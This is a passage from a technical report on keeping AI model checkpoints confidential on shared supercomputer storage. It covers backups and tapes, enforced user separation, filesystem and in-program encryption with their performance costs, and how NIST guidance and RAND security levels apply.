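In 2024 CSCS had about 2,230 tape cartridges for its backup and archive system, each holding 18 TB, according to Passerini. One cartridge can hold 18 full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model, or nearly 130 sets of its 16-bit weights, and is small enough to carry out of the building in a coat pocket. QMUL keeps its tapes at a different location from its cluster, which protects them from a fire in the machine room but requires securing a second site.

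Encryption would largely solve this problem. LTO-9 drives, the type CSCS uses, can encrypt data as they write it, which makes a stolen or discarded cartridge useless without the key. Destroying a key also makes every tape encrypted with it unreadable, without anyone having to find them. The CSCS and QMUL storage guides and OSC's policy do not state whether the centres encrypt their tapes or how they dispose of old ones, so a project has to ask. It should also ask who holds the keys, because drive encryption does not stop staff from restoring a file through the backup system.

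### The loss at Kyoto University

Backup software has to read every file it copies, and often it can delete files too. In 2021, a faulty HPE update caused backup software at Kyoto University to delete about 77 TB, at roughly 220 files a second. Kyoto University's *Data loss in storage* (2021) records that the deletion ran from 17:32 on 14 December until 12:43 on 16 December, about 43 hours.

The backup script included a command to delete its log files once they were more than ten days old. HPE renamed a variable in that command to make the script easier to read, then installed the new version while the old one was still running. HPE explains in its letter, as translated by The Stack, that the system loaded the new script partway through. The variables it needed were undefined, and the command deleted users' files instead of the logs.

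The fault at Kyoto University deleted files that had not changed since 3 December, so a training run in progress would have kept its newest checkpoints but lost older ones it might need to go back to. RCR Wireless' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* reports that about 28 TB of the data had no backup, including about 8 TB of actual research data.

The Kyoto case is evidence of what the software could access, though nobody is known to have stolen anything. An intruder who controlled the software could have used its normal functions to copy the files. Similarly, the system that backs up project space at CSCS also runs the scripts that clean scratch, so control of it could give access to both.

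According to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*, the university removed the faulty deletion step and changed how backups treat files that users have deleted. Previously, the next backup run deleted the backup copy as well, but now the system keeps it for about a week. This gives researchers time to recover files they deleted by accident, but it also means that a copy of an exposed checkpoint remains for about a week after the original is deleted.

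### One checkpoint under CSCS rules

Suppose Anna's team has a large project on CSCS's machine learning platform. Large projects last 12 months, and hers runs for the whole of 2026. On 1 March, a training job saves a checkpoint to her personal scratch on Capstor. On day 20, she decides to keep it and copies it to the project's directory on Store.

| Day | Date | What happens | Where copies remain |
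|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The job writes the checkpoint | Scratch |
| 20 | 21 March | Anna copies it to Store | Scratch, Store |
| 21 | 22 March | The daily backup has copied it to tape | Scratch, Store, tape |
| 50 | 20 April | The scratch copy qualifies for deletion | Store, tape |
| 305 | 31 December | The project ends and CSCS turns off its backup | Store, possibly tape |
| 395 | 31 March 2027 | CSCS removes the project's data | Possibly tape |

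The scratch file would have qualified for deletion on day 30 if nobody had read it. Copying counts as a read, so when Anna copied the file to preserve the model, she also postponed that date by 20 days, to day 50. If a colleague's evaluation job reads the scratch copy on day 45, with her permission, the date moves to day 75.

The number of people who can read the model changes more than the number of copies. Under the default permissions, only Anna and the centre's staff can open it for the first 20 days. From day 20, every member of the project can open it for 375 days, unless she restricts the directory on Store. The project may gain many members in that time.

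On the machine learning platform, the shortcut `$SCRATCH` points to the flash system, where unread files can be purged after 14 days. If the job had mistakenly used that shortcut and nobody had read the checkpoint, it could have been deleted before Anna tried to copy it.

She can shorten the exposure considerably by checking the copy on Store and then deleting the scratch file on day 20 instead of waiting for the purge. If she will never need to resume training from this checkpoint, she can copy only the 140 GB of weights and leave out the optimizer state, which contains a second copy of the model. She should also close the new directory to other members before copying into it.

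The tape copy is the hardest to remove. If Anna deletes the file from Store on day 60, CSCS may still be able to restore it, and the centre gives no date by which the tape copy will be gone. She would have to ask the staff to delete it and trust that they had. If she encrypts the checkpoint before copying it to Store, the tape will contain only the encrypted version, and she can make that copy useless by destroying the key.

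## Encryption, enforced separation and security standards

Correct permissions protect a checkpoint only until someone changes them. A centre can prevent the worst mistakes by stopping users from making files accessible to everyone. Encryption instead makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key.

### Enforced separation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

The supercomputing centre of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research laboratory, tries to let users share files only through project groups that it has approved. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, explain that nearly everyone on a supercomputer writes software, but few are programmers by training, and a new class of students arrives at universities every autumn. They considered it unrealistic to make all those people and all their programs secure, so they restricted the system instead:

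- Each user's default group contains only that user.
- Root owns every home directory, so users cannot change the permissions at the top of their own.
- A mask in the Linux kernel removes all permissions for "everyone else". It resembles a umask of 007, but users cannot lift it and it also applies to `chmod`.
- ACLs work only among members of a group, and users cannot grant access to a group they don't belong to.
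- Each project group has one or more data stewards, usually the project's leaders, who approve its members and answer for what they do with the data.

If Anna tried to give her checkpoint mode 644 on this system, it would end up with 640. The file's group would normally be her private one, so nobody else could read it. Even if she moved it to a directory that every user can enter, Ben still could not open it.

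The mask did not work on Lustre at first, because Lustre read the umask directly and ignored the new setting. The MIT team wrote a fix, which has been part of Lustre since version 2.7.0. A centre that wants to copy the scheme to another filesystem should test it there first.

The scheme also covers the compute nodes. The scheduler gives each node to one user at a time, and that user can run many small jobs on it. Users can log in only to nodes where they have a job running, and they cannot see each other's processes or jobs, so Ben cannot learn a checkpoint's path from Anna's commands. The centre also clears GPU memory between jobs, because GPUs do not do this themselves and the next user could otherwise find parts of a model there.

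Support staff sometimes need more rights than ordinary users, and the centre has two tools that provide them without giving staff root access. One lets approved staff see everyone's processes, which helps them find the job that is slowing a machine down. The other opens a session with a less restrictive file-permission mask, so staff can make a dataset, program or AI model available to all users.

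Prout and colleagues name one vulnerability that these measures blocked, CVE-2020-27746 in the Slurm scheduler. The centre was already hiding processes, which protected it before the flaw was announced. They also write that the measures "greatly reduced" opportunities for accidental leaks, though they give no count of leaks before or after. The claim is still believable because the mask makes the most common mistake impossible. They list a few remaining gaps, including file names in shared temporary directories and some direct network traffic between nodes.

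The scheme takes work to run. Staff have to create every project group, which some users find bureaucratic. The mask is a set of kernel patches that a centre has to reapply whenever it installs a new kernel. In 2026, it would have had to do this several times in a hurry. Reserving whole nodes can leave processors idle when a user's jobs are small, but it wouldn't affect a large training run, which fills its nodes.

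Enforced separation does not stop members of Anna's project from reading what she shares with the group, and it does not stop root. An intruder who used a kernel flaw to take over Ben's node could still act under Anna's UID, because the mask limits only unprivileged users. The scheme therefore needs nodemaps or encryption as well.

The same team argued in a 2024 talk, Reuther and Prout's *HPC Security*, that centres can no longer rely on a "thick outer shell" or on vetting people. They added that a centre has to work out what an intruder could have reached, even if the intruder only wanted to mine cryptocurrency. This is much easier if a stolen account gives access to only one person's files and a few project directories.

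### Encrypting disks and tapes

A centre can encrypt everything on its disks or tapes. The key is in the drive, on the storage server or in a separate key manager, and the equipment decrypts data automatically whenever someone reads it. A thief who takes a single disk or cartridge cannot use the data on it unless the key is with it.

Disk encryption does not stop anyone who reads the files through a server that already has the key, including a storage administrator or an intruder with root on a client node. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) calls this uniform encryption and points out that it does not separate one user from another. Disk encryption also does not protect tape copies, which need their own encryption.

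### Encrypting in the filesystem client

Since version 2.14, Lustre can encrypt files on the client node before sending them to storage. Buisson explains that the servers then handle only encrypted data and that only client nodes have the keys. This protects file contents both on the network and on disk.

Users can manage the keys themselves with fscrypt, and the University of Tübingen gives its users the commands. A user creates a "protector", such as a passphrase, and then encrypts a folder. The tool stores the folder's key on the Lustre filesystem, locked so that only the protector can unlock it. Running `fscrypt unlock` puts the usable key into the memory of that one node, and `fscrypt lock` removes it. A storage administrator could copy the locked key and try to guess the passphrase, so a short one would give little protection.

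This method can encrypt only an empty directory. If Anna already has checkpoints, she has to copy them into a new encrypted directory and delete the originals. Unencrypted copies may still survive in snapshots or on tape.

Buisson (2022), in *Lustre Client Encryption*, warns that client encryption "is not an ACL mechanism". If a user unlocks an encrypted directory on a login node, other users of that node can read any file in it that the permissions allow them to open. Encryption also leaves file sizes, permissions and timestamps visible to everyone who could see them before. Lustre has encrypted file names too since version 2.15, but those users can still infer from a 140 GB set of weights that the model has about 70 billion parameters.

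The main weakness for long-term storage is backup. Buisson's second 2022 talk, *Lustre Client Encryption*, explained that backup and archiving programs could not copy encrypted files without the key, and with the key they would make a copy in clear text. Buisson proposed a way to copy the encrypted form directly, and Buisson's 2023 talk on *Lustre Client Encryption* reported progress on archiving, but only where the keys are present. A team that relies on this feature should ask what its centre's tapes contain, since they may hold an unencrypted copy of the model or no copy at all.

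Before Lustre had its own encryption, a user could store an encrypted disk image as one large file. Buisson (2018) tested this approach, and 14 of 145 functional tests failed. The approach also needed a second shared filesystem inside the image before several nodes could see each other's changes, so it is a poor choice for training on hundreds of nodes.

GPFS also encrypts on the client node. Each file has its own key, which GPFS encrypts with a master key and stores with the file. Client nodes fetch the master key from a separate key server when they need it. A company and a university laboratory that share the storage can have different master keys. A rogue machine at the laboratory that got around its fileset restriction would then see the company's files only in encrypted form. Separate keys don't protect the company from whoever runs the key server, or from an administrator with root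 on one of the company's own nodes.

### Encrypting in the training program

The training program can encrypt each checkpoint before writing it to the filesystem. This requires no special features from the centre, and every copy of that file, whether in a snapshot, on tape or in a colleague's scratch directory, is encrypted too.

The main difficulty with encrypting checkpoints is where to keep the key. A run that crashes at night has to load its last checkpoint without waiting for someone to type a passphrase. The simplest solution is to keep the key in a file in the user's home directory, but that file is usually on shared storage as well. An administrator, or an intruder using the user's account, could read the key and decrypt the checkpoints.

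Public-key encryption reduces this risk. The program encrypts each checkpoint with a new key, then encrypts that key with the team's public key. Only the matching private key can decrypt the checkpoint keys, and the team can keep it on a computer outside the centre. The training nodes can therefore write checkpoints that they cannot later read. To restart the run, the team supplies the key for one checkpoint, and the older checkpoints stay encrypted.

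An automatic service could supply that key at night, but an intruder who controls the training job could request it from the same service. A team can limit the damage by releasing only the latest checkpoint's key and recording each request. The team also needs a second copy of the private key in a safe place, because losing the only copy would make every checkpoint unreadable.

Encrypting in the program can also reveal tampering, because many encryption methods add a code that no longer matches if the file has changed. Lustre's client encryption adds no such code. Someone without the key could alter a stored file, and the program would load corrupted weights without any warning from the filesystem, though the attacker could not choose what the weights became. Even with a code, someone could replace a checkpoint with an older, genuine one, so the program should also check the step number.

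The following table compares who can read the weights if the permissions or the trust between machines have already failed.

| Reader | Encrypted disks and tapes | Encryption in the filesystem client | Encryption in the training program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a disk or tape | No | No, unless a backup made a clear copy | No |
| Storage administrator | Yes | No | No |
| Root on a node without the key | Yes | No | No |
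| Project member with read permission | Yes | On nodes where the directory is unlocked | Only with the key |
| Root on a node that is training the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, from memory |

The third row is the best argument for encrypting on the client node or in the program. With either method, an intruder acting under Anna's UID also needs the key and has to attack one of the few machines that have it.

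### While a job has the checkpoint open

Ordinary training methods cannot work on encrypted weights, so the weights must be decrypted while the job runs. Under Buisson's design proposal for *Lustre Client Encryption*, the client node's page cache, where Linux keeps recently used file data in memory, always contains clear text. The training program's memory and the GPUs' memory also hold the decrypted weights. Anyone with root access to that node can read at least its main memory, and can usually take the encryption key as well.

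For most files this exposure is short. A researcher might unlock a dataset, use it for an hour and lock it again. But a large training run lasts for months, and each node that reads or writes encrypted checkpoints needs a key for much of that time. Whatever encryption the team chooses, the newest model is therefore exposed on the nodes that train it for the whole run.

Encryption protects checkpoints that no job is using far better than those in use. If a team encrypts 20 older versions and keeps the private key elsewhere, an intruder on the training nodes gets the current model but not the older ones. Because many people share login nodes, the team should decrypt a checkpoint only on a node that it has to itself, then restrict access to the directory and delete temporary copies.

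A centre administrator who manages only the storage servers cannot read a checkpoint that Anna encrypted on another machine. At many centres, though, the same few people probably also have root on the client nodes, so they could read her model while it trains. Encryption can protect the model from them only before and after training.

Some newer processors and GPUs can encrypt the memory of a running job so that the machine's administrator cannot read it, a technique called confidential computing. The centre would have to support it on every node the job uses, and the team would need to verify each node before releasing a key to it.

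### What encryption costs

Buisson measured how much Lustre's client encryption slowed reads and writes on one client node with 20 processor cores, a 100-gigabit network and flash storage. In early benchmarks, large writes slowed by 30 to 35% and reads by 20 to 25%. With Lustre 2.15, writes slowed by 20%, which a change in how the client reuses memory reduced to between 5 and 10%. Reads slowed by less than 10%.

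Encrypting disks in software can slow them far more. Sovereign Cloud Stack's *Impact of disk encryption* (2023) reports worst-case performance losses of 79% for sequential writes and 53% for sequential reads, which is how checkpoints are written and read. Results varied widely, and some tests ran faster with encryption. Drives that encrypt in their own hardware avoid most of this slowdown.

Suppose a 1 TB checkpoint takes 30 seconds to save and 30 seconds to read back without encryption. If encryption reduces throughput by a fraction p, the time becomes

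30 seconds ÷ (1 − p)

| Method | Loss on writes | Loss on reads | Time to save 1 TB | Time to read 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | – | – | 30 s | 30 s |
| Lustre client, improved version | 5–10% | Under 10% | 32–33 s | Up to 33 s |
| Lustre client, early benchmarks | 30–35% | 20–25% | 43–46 s | 38–40 s |
| Disks in software, worst case | 79% | 53% | 143 s | 64 s |

A run that saved every 24 minutes and stopped for each save would lose another 0.2% of its time with the improved Lustre client, or nearly 8% with the worst disk result. The team could reduce the 8% by saving less often, and the best interval under the Young–Daly formula would be about 2.2 times as long. Saving asynchronously, as the Apertus team did, would avoid much of the lost time in either case.

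These figures show the scale of the performance loss but can't be used to predict it for a particular machine. Buisson tested a single, otherwise idle client, whereas a training node's processors are also preparing data. A faster network would also make encryption more likely to be the bottleneck. Even so, a loss of 5 to 10% is small compared with the 53% loss from encrypting all Lustre network traffic in the 2018 cloud test, and client encryption still protects file contents as they cross the network.

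The time needed to encrypt a checkpoint within the training program depends mostly on how many cores share the work. At an illustrative rate of 1 GB per second per core, 1,000 cores could encrypt 1 TB in one second, while a single 20-core node would need 50 seconds. Teams should therefore have each process encrypt its own share of the checkpoint instead of sending everything to a few nodes first.

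### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two documents on supercomputer security. The first, SP 800-223 (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, February 2024), divides a supercomputer into four zones, for access, management, computing and storage, and describes the threats to each. It warns that root access on one compute node may amount to root access on every system in those zones, depending on the configuration. It also advises centres not to let machines outside their security boundary mount the filesystem, because a rogue machine that mounted it would control all the data.

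The document "highly" recommends separate encryption keys for users or groups where possible. It says that even system administrators could not then read a user's data, because they would not have the key. That claim is too optimistic for a training run, because an administrator with root access to the training nodes can take the key from memory. The advice is still sound for stored checkpoints.

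The second document, SP 800-234, is more specific. NIST announced the final version on 4 May 2026 (*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, 2026). SP 800-234 starts from NIST's "moderate" baseline, a standard list of security controls for systems where a breach would do serious but not severe harm. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 of the controls to supercomputers and include protecting AI models among their aims.

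The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) also adapted 60 of 288 controls. The table shows how the draft treats the issues that affect checkpoints most. The final wording may differ.

| Subject | The 2025 draft | Consequence for a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Storage access | Only administrators may log in to storage servers; users reach their files through a mounted filesystem | Keeps users off the servers but leaves the trust in client nodes as it was |
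| Least privilege | Administrators with root should use separate, ordinary accounts for their own work | Fewer programs run with root rights |
| Encryption on the internal network | May be impractical; a private network can replace it | Weights may cross the network in clear text |
| Encryption on disk | Protection may differ between storage systems, according to speed and risk | A centre may decide to leave scratch unencrypted |
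| Tapes and other media | General baseline, without changes | The usual rules on storing, moving and erasing media apply |
| Logging | Storage and compute nodes get lower priority than management and login systems | Reads of a checkpoint may go unrecorded |

The baseline also includes encryption of stored data and backups, and the draft did not relax either control. However, the organisation that runs the system decides which data they cover. A centre could follow the overlay by encrypting its tapes and home directories, yet leave every checkpoint on scratch unencrypted. A project therefore has to ask whether the controls cover its own files.

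Two passages in the draft are poorly suited to protecting unreleased weights. The logging advice gives low priority to the records that would reveal a theft, although it makes sense for a centre with more records than it can handle. A centre could compensate by logging reads only for the nodes or directories of projects that need it. The draft also suggests special handling for long jobs that outlast the deadline for installing a security fix, which a training run that saves regularly seldom needs.

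The draft also notes that a system with several tenants "may need its own security overlay". This applies to a company and a university laboratory that share a filesystem, so neither should assume that a centre following SP 800-234 has dealt with the separation between them.

### Whom the standards bind

NIST wrote both documents under a US law on the security of federal information systems. They are guidelines for federal agencies and don't cover national security systems unless the responsible officials approve. Other organisations may use them voluntarily, so CSCS in Switzerland, LUMI in Finland and CINECA in Italy don't have to follow them. Neither does an American university, unless a contract or grant requires it. Reuther and Prout expect future government-funded projects to include such requirements.

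SP 800-223 describes itself as "a conceptual guide, not a checklist", so even an agency cannot treat it as a test to pass. SP 800-234 is easier to check against, and a project at any centre could use it as a list of questions or write parts of it into a contract.

NIST is now working on security for facilities built specifically for AI. In a July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) name model theft as a major threat and call for separate security requirements for raw data, intermediate data and model weights. Separate requirements would also help on shared supercomputers, where a checkpoint usually gets the same protection as any other large file. NIST also published a draft revision of its storage security guidelines in July (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026).

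The moderate baseline may also be too low for valuable models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that AI data centres start from NIST's high-impact controls until a dedicated standard exists. A public supercomputer could hardly apply these controls to every user without hindering ordinary science, but it could apply them to a separate area, much as Oak Ridge keeps projects with health records or arms-related data on a separate filesystem.

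### Which of RAND's security levels a shared filesystem could meet

NIST's documents list protective measures. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, instead defines five security levels by the strongest kind of attack that a system could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
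|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional who looks for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed group in its routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

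The levels apply to everything that could expose the weights, including offices, staff and suppliers. A project therefore needs more than a secure filesystem to reach a level, though a weak filesystem can keep it from doing so.

A typical shared filesystem, with ordinary permissions and root squash but no nodemaps or file encryption, meets SL1 if the project has set its permissions correctly. It does not reliably meet SL2, because one person with a stolen account and a public kernel flaw such as Copy Fail could read any checkpoint on it until the centre installed a fix. The attack would fit well within a few weeks and $10,000. A centre that patches within days and requires two-factor authentication would come much closer to meeting SL2.

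The typical system cannot meet SL3, which requires protection against insiders. Administrators, vendor engineers and project members can already read the files, and thousands of account holders can log in to the machine. RAND advises concentrating all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. A shared supercomputer instead spreads copies across scratch directories, snapshots and tapes, and lets more people reach them.

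A careful project could probably reach SL2 on shared storage by limiting read access to a group of about five people, setting up a nodemap for the training nodes, encrypting checkpoints in the training program and keeping the private key outside the centre. These measures would also protect stored checkpoints from many insiders, including storage administrators. The training nodes would still fall short of SL3, because the centre's staff have root access there and can read the model from memory. To go further, the project would need its own nodes and filesystem, vetted administrators and a record of every read. It would then share little more than the building and power supply with the centre's other users.

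SL2 may be enough for a university group whose model is similar to ones anyone can download. A developer whose unreleased model would interest a foreign intelligence service needs at least SL4 and should not put the weights on a public supercomputer's shared filesystem.
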